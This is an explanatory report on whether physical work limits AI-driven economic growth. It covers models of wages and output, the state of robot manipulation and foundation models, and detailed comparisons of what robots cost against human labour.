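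The post also cites research on how firms buy from one another. An influential study by Baqaee and Farhi uses an elasticity of 0.001 between the materials and services that firms buy, which means firms can hardly substitute one for another. Numbers this low may overstate the bottleneck in the long run, because a firm that can't replace steel with plastic this year might redesign its product within ten years. For now, neither 12.9 nor 0.6 deserves much confidence. The value is probably below 1 for food, housing and nursing, which people can't replace with information, but a value below 1 is consistent with almost any ceiling.

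### Wages that rise and then fall

Körding and Marinescu wrote their paper mainly to find out how automation affects wages. As AI takes over intelligence tasks, it has two opposing effects on wages. The *scale effect* raises them because more intelligence output makes physical workers more productive. For example, a builder with perfect plans and no missing deliveries gets more done in a day. The *reallocation effect* lowers them because people who used to work at desks move into physical jobs, where more workers share the same number of machines.

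In the baseline, the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers inside the physical sector is also 0.6. The wage is then proportional to (Y/b)^(1/s), where Y is output, b is the share of workers in the physical sector, and s is the elasticity of 0.6. Suppose b starts at 30 percent and automation raises output by 10 percent. Wages rise by about 5 percent if b rises to 32 percent, but fall by 13.5 percent if b rises to 36 percent.

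Automation therefore lowers wages in this version of the model only if the share of workers in intelligence jobs falls and output grows too little to make up for it. (Their magazine article reverses the first condition and warns of a *rising* intelligence share.) The paper cites Hampole and colleagues (2025), whose estimates imply that AI had, if anything, reduced the share of workers in jobs such as food preparation, because firms that don't use AI were growing more slowly. According to the model, automation should have been raising wages at that point.

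In the baseline run, wages rise and then fall steeply as the last intelligence tasks are automated. This pattern depends on choices with little evidence behind them. Körding and Marinescu set two of the model's weights, including a = 0.20, specifically to illustrate a rise followed by a fall. With a = 0.35, wages rise throughout.

The baseline run also keeps the amount of AI fixed while AI spreads to more and more tasks. Körding and Marinescu intend this to represent the short run, but it fits badly with their premise that AI grows extraordinarily fast. In another set of runs, AI takes over all intelligence tasks within five years while its quantity keeps growing. If AI doubles every six months, wages rise quickly and level off. If it doubles every two years, they rise more slowly but still don't fall. Wages do fall if AI doubles every two years and s is 1.33, so that intelligence products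 can readily replace physical ones, but they later start growing again and have no upper limit.

Easy substitution is therefore good for output, but it can hurt workers during the transition. If people are happy with a virtual tutor or a virtual concert, the economy can grow through cheap intelligence, but there is less demand for the physical work that displaced workers move into. More machines help both output and workers. When the two researchers double the stock of physical capital in their model, wages rise faster and reach a higher peak. They suggest subsidising investment in sectors such as construction.

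All of these results assume that firms can't profitably replace physical workers with robots. Körding and Marinescu say wages would fall to zero if machines could replace all labour. For nearly the same case, Restrepo concludes that wages would stay above zero, because computing power is scarce and has other uses, so a worker who saves some of it is still worth paying. Wages then settle at or below the cost of the computing needed to do the same work, and labour's share of total income shrinks towards zero.

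### Baumol's cost disease

In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming, often become a smaller part of the economy, while those with slow growth, including many services, become a larger part. A barber today gives about as many haircuts a day as a barber did a century ago. But factory wages have risen, so barbershops have to pay more to keep barbers from leaving for better jobs, and haircuts get more expensive compared with manufactured goods. Economists call this *Baumol's cost disease*.

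The same thing happens in the formula when s is below 1. In the worked example, half of all spending goes on physical output when I = 1. At I = 100 and s = 0.5, the physical share is 99 percent, because intelligence has become so cheap that people spend almost nothing on it. At s = 2, the physical share falls to 9 percent. Epoch AI cites British textiles as a historical example of this second pattern. Powered looms and spinning machines made textiles much cheaper during the Industrial Revolution, and the industry became a larger part of the economy.

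The growth rate of Y is the average of the growth rates of P and I, weighted by the share of spending on each. Suppose that physical output grows at 3.4 percent a year, the average for US capital input between 1987 and 2024, and that intelligence output doubles every six months. With s = 0.5 and equal shares at the start, the economy first grows at a rate of about 71 percent a year. After three and a half years, intelligence output is about a hundred times physical output but accounts for only 1 percent of spending, and growth is below 5 percent. Two years later, growth is about 3.5 percent, and output relative to physical capacity has nearly doubled, which is the most it can rise under these assumptions.

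In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) applied Baumol's idea to AI. They argue that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". They found that even if AI produces new ideas as well as goods, which could in principle make growth explode, the sectors that are hardest to improve can hold growth back. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) calls hard-to-improve tasks weak links and argues that growth will speed up only once machines have taken over the vast majority of them. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) quantify this effect for the United States.

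People can gain a lot even when the economy as a whole grows slowly. Coey (2025), in *Beware arguments from cost disease*, considers the aggregate growth rate mostly a distraction and would rather ask how much AI raises productivity in each sector. In the example above, growth returns to normal within about five years, but living standards have roughly doubled on top of ordinary growth.

### Essential work and the cost of automating it

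Restrepo gives an exact test for whether a kind of work is essential. Work is a *bottleneck* if, whenever the economy grows without limit, either the amount of that work or the value of one more unit of it also grows without limit. Restrepo's likely examples include producing food, shelter and energy. Work is *supplementary* if the economy could grow forever while both the amount of that work and the value of one more unit of it stayed bounded. Hospitality, design and literature might be supplementary, since people would miss them but could get richer without more of them.

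Physical work can be a bottleneck in Restrepo's sense without capping growth. In Körding and Marinescu's formula, it meets that definition even at s = 2, where output has no ceiling, because the value of an extra unit of P keeps rising as intelligence grows.

Restrepo finds that the economy eventually automates every bottleneck, assuming that computers can do all work with a finite amount of computing power and that computing power keeps growing. If an essential task were left to people, its output would stand still while everything else expanded, and the task would become more valuable until it was worth automating. Once the bottlenecks are automated, output grows at the same rate as computing power. If AI also does the scientific work, output grows faster than computing power, but still at a steady rate.

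To include physical work, Restrepo assumes that computers can operate machines, and treats computing power as a bundle of computation and energy. But the bundle must also contain robots and buildings, and if production needs all of these in fixed proportions, output can grow only as fast as the slowest-growing of them. In *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) add that scarce materials such as rare earth minerals could also limit growth. They write that Restrepo's result would hold only if AI replaced materials, space and energy as well as labour.

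Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, separates physical tasks from cognitive ones and assumes the physical ones are much harder to automate. For s = 1, Bara proves that if even one essential physical task is impossible to automate, workers keep a fixed share of income forever. Output can still grow without limit in this case. Growth would be slower than in Restrepo's version but could still be fast.

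If automating physical work is very expensive but possible, the workers' share lasts only for a time. In Bara's numerical example, physical work takes ten million times as much computing as cognitive work, and computing power grows at about 22 percent a year. Machines take over cognitive work after 11.5 years and physical work after about 92. Both dates depend heavily on the assumed growth rate. If computing power doubled every six months, as in Körding and Marinescu's fast scenario, machines would take over physical work after about 13 years. But Bara's economy has only about 500,000 full-time workers, and replacing more would take longer. The example also leaves out the cost of building robots, because it counts only computing.

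### When physical output can grow

The main objection to the ceiling is that it assumes physical output, P, is fixed. A reader of Körding's essay suggests that robots may be held back mainly by a lack of intelligence and only slightly by their hardware. If so, better AI would speed up robotics almost as much as it speeds up desk work. The formula gives this objection some support, because anything that doubles P also doubles the ceiling.

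Moving workers is the quickest way to increase P. In *GATE* (2025), an economic model from Epoch AI, bottlenecks weaken when people move quickly from automated tasks to the remaining ones. But the number of workers is limited. In Körding and Marinescu's baseline, raising the share of workers in physical jobs from 30 to 100 percent increases physical output by only about 70 percent, because they all have to share the existing machines.

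The economy could also build more machines, but this too runs into diminishing returns if the machines still need human operators. Once all workers are in the physical sector, doubling the machines in the baseline raises physical output by about half, and an unlimited number of machines would raise it only about fivefold. AI can remove this ceiling only by producing machines that work without people.

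Suppose physical output depends only on the number of machines. Suppose too, with invented numbers, that the economy spends a tenth of its output on new machines and that 5 percent of machines wear out each year. Before AI, when P and I are equal, the stock of machines grows by 5 percent a year and doubles in about 14 years. If s = 0.5, unlimited intelligence doubles the output from each machine. New machines then add 20 percent to the stock each year, so after wear it grows by 15 percent a year and doubles in under five years. If s = 0.7, the stock grows by about 45 percent a year and doubles in less than two years.

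The objection is therefore right that output no longer has a ceiling in this example. Saturation limits the growth rate instead, because extra intelligence can raise each machine's output only so far. These rates would be lower if factories took years to build, and higher if AI found ways to make machines cheaper or longer-lasting.

In the model from Farboodi, Koh and Xia's *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), production generates data, data makes machines better at more tasks, and firms reinvest in more machines. Growth then becomes explosive even when tasks are strong complements, while wages stagnate in the long run. If the stock of machines stays fixed, full automation comes very slowly, and people still do a long tail of tasks more cheaply than machines. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a similar result by Davidson and colleagues, who find that growth can explode despite bottlenecks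 if automation advances fast enough.

These models show that complementarity alone doesn't rule out very fast growth. But Farboodi and colleagues assume that, with enough data, machines can become productive at any task, from building financial models to performing surgery. Körding and Marinescu assume the opposite about physical work. They propose relabelling the two sectors as a "human domain" and a "machine domain" and keeping the same formula if robots do learn most of it. The ceiling would then depend on the work machines still couldn't do profitably, which might be a very small part of the physical work people do today.

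## What robots can and cannot do with objects

Many of the physical tasks that machines still can't do involve *manipulation*, which means grasping, moving, assembling or otherwise handling objects, as opposed to travelling through a space.

In August 2026, a humanoid robot in Beijing ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's world record, but it couldn't stop and crashed into the padded barrier beyond the finish line. The investors Candelon and Asséo describe the race in *The jagged frontier gets a body* (2026) and write that clearing a cluttered kitchen table is still a research problem.

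### Why handling objects is harder than moving around

Robots already deliver food, drive mining trucks and inspect underwater pipes, but most handling of objects remains in the laboratory. *Where Autonomy Works*, an assessment for Epoch AI (Rivière and Denain, 2026), attributes this partly to the precision that handling requires. A robot can be 10 centimetres off course when crossing a room without doing any harm, but it needs to be more precise when reaching for a glass. Simulations of movement through a space are also more realistic than simulations of handling, so movement skills learned in simulation transfer better to real robots.

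Handling objects often requires far more precision than a robot's vision provides. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, a general AI model that OpenAI released in September 2026. In three simulated tasks, Astra's distance estimates from camera images were off by an average of 1.9 to 3.8 centimetres, which is accurate enough for approaching a table but not for plugging in a cable.

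When a robot touches something, it has to control how hard it pushes as well as where its hand goes. An arm moving through air meets almost no resistance, but once it presses against a shelf, moving another millimetre can take a lot of force. Soft objects such as cables make this harder because they twist and sag while the robot holds them. The robot's hand, or the object in it, may also block the camera's view at the moment of contact.

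Many mistakes cannot be undone. A delivery robot can go back after a wrong turn, but spilling a drink leaves a robot with a different and harder task. In one simulated test, Astra knocked over a half-built tower while reaching for the next block.

Handling objects also depends on knowledge that people rarely write down. A machinist knows that a long, thin brass part will bend away from the cutting tool, and may start with a much thicker bar so that the surrounding metal supports the cut. In early 2025, leading general AI models could not plan how to make such a part. Most misread the picture of it, and the best one proposed clamping the end that needed a hole. By October 2026, a general model could steer a robot arm by itself, but it still made mistakes of this kind. When Zhou and colleagues told Astra to open a drawer and put a bowl inside, it opened the drawer, which blocked its way to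 the bowl.

### How a robot turns pictures into movement

Most of the leading companies now use a *robot foundation model*, a large neural network that engineers first train on broad data and then adapt to particular robots and tasks. The most common type is the vision-language-action model. Told to put a towel in a basket, a robot with such a model works roughly as follows:

1. Its cameras take pictures, and sensors in its joints measure the position of the arm and gripper.
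2. A network that has already learned from images and text on the web combines the pictures with the instruction. Thanks to this earlier learning, the robot may recognise a basket unlike any in its own training.
3. Another part of the network produces a short sequence of movements. For a simple arm, each movement can be seven numbers: three for the change in position, three for the rotation and one for the gripper. Some models choose these numbers one after another, as a chatbot chooses words. Others start with random numbers and refine them into a smooth path.
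4. Ordinary control software works out the joint angles and drives the motors.
5. The robot takes new pictures and repeats the process until the towel is in the basket.

A related type, the world action model, also predicts what the cameras will see next. Humanoids also need a layer for balance. Candelon and Asséo describe the system of Figure, a Californian company, in which a small network keeps the robot upright, a second turns what the robot sees into actions, and a third, slower one plans. The balance network replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code.

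Robots have no equivalent of the internet's text to learn from, so companies must produce much of the data themselves. The usual method is *teleoperation*, in which a person steers the robot remotely while it records images and movements. The inventor of a set of household challenges for humanoids told Scientific American (*He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*) that the operator repeats a task hundreds of times, and engineers then train a model on the recordings.

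More demonstrations don't guarantee success. Google DeepMind used 2,000 demonstrations to teach a robot to lace a shoe that started in an easy position, and the robot succeeded 70 percent of the time. With 3,000 demonstrations for a messier starting position, it succeeded 40 percent of the time.

Companies also train robots in simulation, let them practise by trial and error, or record people using hand-held grippers. Videos of people at work are an attractive source of training data because they are plentiful, but they don't record how hard somebody squeezed. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) list three systems from July and August 2026 that learn a task from a single demonstration. One of them, HOST, uses a video of a person.

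Broad training seems to help. The Toyota Research Institute compared a pretrained model with models that had each learned only one task, in 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated attempts. The pretrained model did as well or better on nearly all tasks. But engineers still have to add task-specific training for the hardest tasks.

### Epoch AI's grades

In February 2026, Rivière and Denain graded fourteen tasks by how well the best available robot could do them without human control. They used five grades:

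- *Early research stage*: robots have shown only fragments of the task.
- *Significant limits in lab*: robots have shown individual skills, but under severe constraints.
- *Validated in lab*: robots can do most of the task fairly reliably in controlled surroundings.
- *Pilot deployment*: robots do the task in the real world, but only in a few places or under restrictions.
- *Production deployment*: robots do the task commercially and have proved their economic value.

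All three navigation tasks had reached at least the pilot stage, but warehouse picking was the only one of the eleven object-handling tasks to do so. Of the other ten, three had been validated in the laboratory, five had significant limits and two were in early research. The table shows the main cases.

| Task | Grade | Success | Speed | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking varied items in a warehouse | Production | Over 99% | Close to human | Thousands of items, in a fixed setting |
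| Sorting packages | Validated in lab | About 95% over one hour | 4 times slower | Not shown |
| Folding laundry | Validated in lab | 95% for T-shirts, 75% for jeans | About 5 times slower for towels, 20 for an inside-out T-shirt | 50 new items in a new home |
| Connecting cables inside a computer | Significant limits | 100% for rigid plugs in open ports | 27 seconds per plug | No robot has tried the full task |
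| Assembling furniture | Early research | Fragments only | Not known | Not shown |
| Cooking simple meals | Early research | Fragments only | About half of human speed | Not shown |

*Transfer* is a robot's ability to do a learned task with new objects or in new places without retraining. Rivière and Denain consider the lack of it the main obstacle to wider use. For example, Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, showed a robot unlocking a door with a key. The robot turned the key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, which suggests it had trained on that particular lock.

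Robots need less transfer in warehouses because the owners can arrange the surroundings to suit them. Amazon's Vulcan, an arm that picks and stows items ranging from books to bags of sweets, works in an area without people and calls for help when it gets stuck. Laundries can make the work equally uniform. DYNA Robotics' machines folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99 percent passed the quality check. Nobody has matched that record with a family's mixed laundry.

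The best evidence that robot skills transfer to new homes comes from Physical Intelligence's π0.5 model. After training on data from about 104 homes, it tidied bedrooms in homes it had never seen. It did nearly as well as a model that had trained in those homes, though it often failed on the first try. This suggests that varied training data can replace training in the customer's own home, at least for a task that tolerates mistakes, such as tidying.

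Small error rates add up over long tasks. A robot that succeeds at each step 95 percent of the time and can't recover from mistakes will complete ten steps in a row only about 60 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, it will complete them about 90 percent of the time. This is one reason wiping a counter is much closer to commercial use than cleaning a whole kitchen.

Rivière and Denain worry less about speed. Robots are typically three to ten times slower than people but can work 20 hours a day, so a robot can do between two and nearly seven hours of human work in a day. Slowness matters little if a robot folds laundry while the family is out, but in a factory it could mean buying several robots to replace one person.

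### General models at the controls

The grades predate the recent success of general AI models at controlling robots. As recently as July 2026, *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) found that such models could rarely use a simulated arm to complete simple kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on the stove. Success rates ranged from 0 to 5.5 percent. The models did far better when they supervised a robot foundation model, but the foundation model did even better on its own. The best general models helped only on new tasks that the foundation model couldn't do.

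Two months later, Zhang and colleagues tested Astra on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tabletop tasks. Astra succeeded in 22.5 percent of 2,100 attempts, a higher rate than any of the 40 specialised robot models on the public leaderboard. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 managed 0.9 percent with the same controls. The comparison with the specialised models slightly favours Astra because only Astra received a written description of each task and its scoring.

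Astra's average hides an uneven profile. The table compares its success rates with those of DM0.5, the best specialised model.

| Type of task | Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Following open-ended instructions | 31.0% | 2.1% |
| Coping with new objects and layouts | 30.5% | 11.0% |
| Remembering earlier events | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| Completing many steps | 8.3% | 19.5% |
| Precise handling | 4.0% | 16.8% |

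Astra does well on tasks the specialised models struggle with, but poorly on those that need dexterity. It completed an equation with blocks in 40 percent of attempts, which no specialised model could do. It never managed to insert tubes into a rack, which the best specialised model did 59 percent of the time.

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports that Astra scored much higher on RoboDojo, 81.9 percent, when the researchers let it study recorded demonstrations and take up to ten times the usual number of steps. The extra steps roughly tripled its success rate, because Astra often detected that an action had failed and tried something else. This is good evidence that Astra can correct its own mistakes, but only when they do no lasting damage.

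Results on real robots are worse. In Zhou and colleagues' real-world tests, Astra succeeded in only 40 percent of attempts without demonstrations. It reliably picked things up and put them down, but it failed some of the more constrained tasks every time, and repeated corrections could make a task take about 20 minutes. Zhang and colleagues stopped their real-world trials because Astra repeatedly moved unsafely, sometimes damaging the equipment. In a third set of trials, on eight robot set-ups, Astra did well at grasping objects on a table but struggled with soft objects, precise contact and long tasks. Wear, safety and the need to act in time kept it from retrying as freely as it had in simulation.

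Even the evidence for transfer is mixed. In Zhou and colleagues' simulated tests, showing Astra a demonstration of the same task in a slightly different scene raised its success rate from 64 to as much as 86 percent. But when Zhang and colleagues showed it one demonstration with the objects arranged differently, its success rate fell from 22.9 to 17.9 percent, or to 12.9 percent if the demonstration was in words. Astra may have done worse because it copied positions from the demonstration that no longer fitted. The third team also found that demonstrations helped less the more the new task differed from them.

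AI models that show good judgement in conversation don't always show it when controlling a robot. Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested the latest Claude models on everyday situations, first as written hypotheticals and then with the models controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written hypotheticals, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when controlling the robot. One of the smaller models brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so these rates don't predict how often a household robot would make such mistakes.

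None of these results would lift a task to a higher Epoch grade. A 40 percent success rate is far below the 99 percent that warehouses expect, and no robot in these trials assembled furniture or cooked a meal from a new recipe. But the results weaken the assumption that a robot needs many demonstrations of every new task, since Astra did some tasks with none. The best general model also improved very quickly, going from rare successes to the top of a robotics leaderboard within a few months, though the early and late results came from different tests.

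Candelon and Asséo expect robots to handle objects on assembly lines within three years, restock shelves within five, and provide general help at home within 10 to 15. Asséo helps sell robots in Europe and so has a financial reason to be optimistic, which makes the long estimate for household robots more striking.

### Project Fetch

Two experiments at Anthropic tested more directly whether general intelligence carries over to robots. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes one from August 2025, in which eight employees with little robotics experience formed two teams, each with a four-legged robot and a beach ball. Only one team could use Claude. Both teams' tasks included connecting a computer to the robot's camera and distance sensor, writing a program to steer the robot, and finally making it find and fetch the ball by itself.

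Both teams finished four programming tasks, which took the team with Claude 181 minutes and the other team 361 minutes. Claude helped most with connecting to the robot. The team without it gave up on the easiest method after reading false claims online and eventually needed a hint from the organisers. Neither team got the robot to fetch the ball on its own. Claude Opus 4.1, the model the first team used, couldn't even connect to the robot without human help.

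Less than a year later, *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) gave the job to Claude Opus 4.7. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first instruction and approved the model's commands. Opus 4.7 finished the same four tasks in an average of 9 minutes and 35 seconds, about 19 times faster than the team with Claude. But it also failed to fetch the ball. It could move the robot behind the ball and knock the ball towards the starting point, but not with enough control.

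Opus 4.7 mostly sped up intelligence tasks, as this report defines them. Finding the right connection and writing a working program for a robot are much like other programming. Fetching the ball requires watching where it rolls and adjusting the next push. People learned to do this with a hand controller after some practice.

A more experienced researcher later programmed the same kind of robot to fetch the ball, so the robot itself was not the obstacle. Ilie and colleagues think Claude could probably do it too with more time and better tools. In other tests with a real robot dog, Berman and colleagues found that every model failed to complete a loop around the office, usually because it lost track of where it was or misjudged a corner. One model charged at a glass door because it saw its target reflected there.

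Reaction time is part of the problem. Controlling a legged robot's joints in real time takes about 83 decisions a second, but the models that Berman and colleagues tested made one every few seconds. In most of their joint-control tests, they paused the simulation while the model chose its next action. Faster chips or smaller models may close this gap. A fast balance controller already lets Astra direct a humanoid without controlling every step.

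### Missing intelligence or missing hands

If robots mainly lack intelligence, as the reader of Körding's essay suggested, better AI could improve existing robots almost overnight. If the problem is hardware, people must invent better hands and sensors, then manufacture and install them. So the cause of the lag affects how long the physical bottleneck would last after AI surpasses people at desk work.

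Erdil gives a reason to think that software is what limits robots. The human brain has about 100 trillion connections, but the genome holds only about 400 megabytes of information, far too little to specify each one. Evolution can therefore have shaped only the brain's general design, instincts and way of learning, so each child has to learn to move. Erdil estimates that a brain does roughly as much calculation as a single H100, a widely used AI chip, and that leading AI systems already use more computing and data than a brain does. If people are still better at perception and movement, they must have better learning algorithms for those skills.

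This comparison is less convincing for movement than for language. Today's AI systems learned mainly from text and images, whereas a child spends years picking things up and dropping them. The robots' disadvantage could therefore come from a lack of suitable data as much as from worse algorithms, and a better hand would not solve either problem.

Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* agrees that data is a problem but argues that even perfect software would soon run into the limits of current hardware. An average man can lift 20 kilograms with each hand. NASA's Robonaut 2 hand can carry 9 kilograms, and the Shadow hand, which its maker calls the most advanced five-fingered robot hand in the world, can carry 4. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, while the two robot hands the essay cites have 17 and 94 sensors. Electric motors also become weaker and less practical as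 they get smaller, which is a problem for robot fingers.

A reader makes a strong reply in a comment under the essay. People can steer an unfamiliar robot fairly well after a few hours of practice, so an AI that was better than people at thinking should be able to do so too. The commenter recalls a video, perhaps ten years old, of a remotely steered robot folding sheets and clearing a table in a messy house. A robot's hardware is good enough for any task it can do with a person at the controls, including every task that robots have learned from teleoperation.

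Astra shows early signs of this ability. Zhang and colleagues chose eight object arrangements in which it could already pick up the right item, then altered its camera images or controls without telling it. It still succeeded in six of the eight when they mirrored the images, and in four when they reversed the directions of movement. Eight attempts per condition is weak evidence, but a person makes this kind of adjustment when learning to steer an unfamiliar machine.

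Touch may also matter less than it seems. Given enough demonstrations, Physical Intelligence's robots learned to insert a key and spread peanut butter using only cameras, although the inventor of the household challenges had thought both tasks would require force sensors. But the robots were slow and succeeded in only about 52 percent of attempts across the company's versions of the household challenges.

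Zhou and colleagues tested the value of touch more directly on five simulated tasks, such as inserting a plug. Astra succeeded 14 percent of the time with camera images alone, 30 percent when it also received raw images from touch sensors, and 50 percent when it received the measured forces as numbers. Better sensors therefore helped a great deal without any change to the AI, but much of the gain came from software that put the readings in a form Astra could use.

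In many household and factory tasks, robots probably lag mostly because they lack intelligence and data. Better AI could help with both, for example by designing training methods that need fewer demonstrations. But it would still have to test these methods on real robots, which is slower and more expensive than testing a program that solves maths problems.

Hardware explains more of the lag in tasks that need strength, endurance or a very fine touch. Better software will not let a hand built to carry 4 kilograms lift a sack of cement. ARIA, a British research funding agency, supports work on artificial skin, artificial muscles and replacements for gearboxes. An AI could suggest where to put the sensors in a robot's skin, but Inference Magazine points out that a simulation is an imperfect substitute for seeing how the material holds up after a month of heavy use. Batteries limit endurance,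 and even the best four-legged robots run for only about two hours on a charge.

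## What robots cost compared with people

A robot that can do a job may still cost more than the person who does it now. A robot is *cost-competitive* when it costs less than a human worker for the same amount of finished work. Robots are cost-competitive for very little of the work they can do today.

### Anthropic's estimate

The most detailed estimate comes from the same Anthropic study that put physical tasks at 46 percent of US working hours. It defines a robot as any autonomous physical machine that senses and acts, which includes a self-driving taxi but not a machine that repeats one movement without sensing.

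The researchers went through about 19,000 tasks in some 900 occupations. They had Claude judge whether a robot could do each task, and in which of three settings:

- a place designed around the robot, such as an assembly line
- a fairly orderly workplace, such as a warehouse
- an unpredictable place, such as a street.

Robots can do 74 percent of physical work in at least one of these settings, which comes to 34 percent of all working hours. This looks far more optimistic than Rivière and Denain's grades, in which only one of eleven object-handling tasks had left the laboratory. Much of the difference is probably because Anthropic includes driving and carrying, and counts a task even if a robot can do it only on a purpose-built line.

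The researchers then estimated the yearly cost of having robots do the same amount of work as a person. Nakamura (2026), in *ロボットは、人より安く働けるか* ("Can robots work more cheaply than people?"), lists the main items as purchase, installation, maintenance, electricity and human supervision. On this basis, robots are cheaper than people for only 0.3 percent of work. The United States has roughly 160 million workers, so this equals about half a million jobs.

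Packing is one of the few occupations where robots can compete on cost, and they can do 97 percent of its tasks. Welding is much less promising. Robots with cameras and AI can weld, but a welder also moves large parts into position, climbs ladders and inspects the finished joint. Choi reports that automating all of that would cost about five times as much as employing a person. Each extra task may need its own equipment, which stands idle while the robot welds.

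Driving and warehouse jobs are highly exposed to today's robots, but nursing and general repair are not. Workers in exposed jobs are more likely than others to be male, and they tend to have less education and lower pay. Their low pay gives them some protection, because a robot has to cost less to undercut them. When Anthropic adds the tasks that language models can do or speed up, about 80 percent of working time is exposed to robots or language models.

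Occupations more exposed to robots have lost more employment and pay over the past 50 years. This suggests that the index tracks actual exposure to robots, although some of the lost jobs may have gone to factories abroad.

All of these figures are estimates. They rest on judgements, mostly made by Claude, rather than on timings of the 19,000 tasks. Where Claude had no example of a robot doing a task, it sometimes inferred the answer from a similar task. The result for cost is still fairly robust, at least to moderate errors. If robots were 20 percent cheaper, the share of work in which they could compete would rise from 0.3 percent to only 0.8 percent.

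### The cost of an hour of human work

A robot's price says little until one knows how much work the robot will do. The useful measure is the cost of the work that a person would finish in an hour:

Cost per human-equivalent hour = (purchase price ÷ lifetime working hours + upkeep per hour + supervision per hour) ÷ speed relative to a person

Suppose a robot costs $100,000, lasts three years and works 5,000 hours a year, or nearly 14 hours every day. All the numbers in this example are invented.

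1. Spreading the price over 15,000 hours gives $6.67 an hour.
2. Upkeep, including electricity and repairs, adds $2.
3. One supervisor who costs $30 an hour watches five robots, which adds $6 per robot.
4. The robot therefore costs $14.67 for each hour it runs.
5. It works at half the speed of a person, so it takes two hours to do an hour of human work. The cost per human-equivalent hour is $29.33.

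If a human worker also costs $30 an hour, the firm saves 67 cents, which is hardly enough to justify switching to robots. The next table shows the cost when one or two of the assumptions change.

| Change to the example | Cost per human-equivalent hour |
|---|---|
| None | $29.33 |
| The robot costs half as much | $22.67 |
| One supervisor watches 20 robots | $20.33 |
| The robot is free | $16.00 |
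| The robot works at human speed | $14.67 |
| Human speed, and one supervisor for 20 robots | $10.17 |
| A quarter of human speed | $58.67 |
| One supervisor for each robot | $77.33 |

Doubling the robot's speed saves more than getting the robot for free, because it halves every part of the cost per task, including the supervisor's pay, while a cheaper robot reduces only the hardware part. Better AI could make robots faster by planning their movements well, and could reduce supervision by helping them recover from their own mistakes. In this example, AI could cut the cost by about 65 percent even if hardware never got cheaper.

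AI can't always double a robot's speed, though. Some robots are slow because they pause to work out what to do next, and others because their motors are weak or because moving faster near people would be dangerous. Software helps much more with the pauses than with weak motors or safety limits.

Speed here means finished work per hour, so mistakes lower it. If a tenth of the robot's work has to be redone, its effective speed falls from 50 to 45 percent of a person's, and the cost rises to $32.59. Broken goods would raise the cost further. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that grades robots by commercial viability, therefore considers output only after a robot has proved reliable.

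Supervision also limits how much labour robots can save. Five robots working at half human speed do the work of two and a half people, but one person has to watch them. At a fifth of human speed, they would replace one worker and require one supervisor, so they would save no labour.

The formula leaves out the cost of setting the robot up, which can matter a great deal in small firms. Suppose a workshop changes its product every month and pays an engineer $4,000 each time to adapt the robot. If the robot runs 5,000 hours a year, this adds $9.60 to each hour it runs, or $19.20 to each human-equivalent hour. Chaddha and Minevich (2026), in *Does a robot cost $2 or $35 an hour?*, call such a robot an ongoing integration project rather than autonomous labour.

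General AI may lower this cost sooner than it improves dexterity. In the robot-dog experiment by Ilie and colleagues, Claude mainly sped up the programming. If AI also sped up the workshop's programming, much of the engineer's bill would disappear, but somebody would still have to build a new clamp when the product changed shape.

### What companies charge

Published estimates of what humanoid robots cost range from $2 to more than $35 an hour, largely because they measure different things. Chaddha and Minevich trace the $2 figure to the consulting firm Roland Berger, which counted energy, software, network and scheduled maintenance but left out the cost of the robot itself. The bank JPMorgan estimated $10 to $12. Reports on early industrial installations give more than $35, and some estimates of this kind include long idle periods and a lot of human supervision.

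Most of these figures are also costs per hour of robot time, so they understate the cost of the work if the robot is slower than a person. JPMorgan thinks it currently takes about two humanoids to match one worker. At that rate, its estimate of $10 to $12 per robot-hour becomes $20 to $24 for the work a person does in an hour.

The clearest public figures come from Agility Robotics, an Oregon company that had to publish its plans before it listed on the stock market. Its robot, Digit, picks up and carries bins in warehouses and factories. Digit has birdlike legs, and grippers or claws for hands (O'Brien, 2026, *Agility Robotics heads to Wall Street in a $2.5B bet*). The company's customers include Toyota and the Latin American online retailer Mercado Libre.

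The Robot Report, a trade publication, gives prices for the next version of Digit. Customers can buy one for about $200,000, plus a $20,000 set-up fee and $36,000 a year for software and maintenance. They can also rent one for $8,500 a month, plus a $25,000 set-up fee. Over the robot's expected five-year life, buying costs about $400,000 and renting costs $535,000.

| Hours worked per year | Buying, per robot hour | Renting, per robot hour |
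|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (one shift) | $40 | $53.50 |
| 4,000 (two shifts) | $20 | $26.75 |
| 7,300 (20 hours every day) | $10.96 | $14.66 |

Agility assumes that a warehouse worker costs $30 an hour in wages, benefits and other costs. A customer who buys Digit therefore breaks even at about 2,700 hours a year, and one who rents it at about 3,600. A warehouse that runs a single shift would lose money either way.

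The comparison also assumes that Digit works as fast as a person. If it took two Digits to replace one worker, as JPMorgan estimates for humanoids in general, a buyer would need to run each robot for more than 5,300 hours a year to break even. Any supervisors the buyer had to provide would raise that number.

Chaddha and Minevich conclude that software improves a robot's productivity, while only longer hours lower its cost per hour. The claim about cost is too strong, since better software also reduces supervision. But they are right that the schedule matters. A hotel that needs beds made between ten and two can't keep a specialised bed-making robot busy all night, however good its software is. If the robot's skills transferred to cleaning the lobby and unloading deliveries, it would be more useful and would also cost less per hour, because its price would be spread over more hours.

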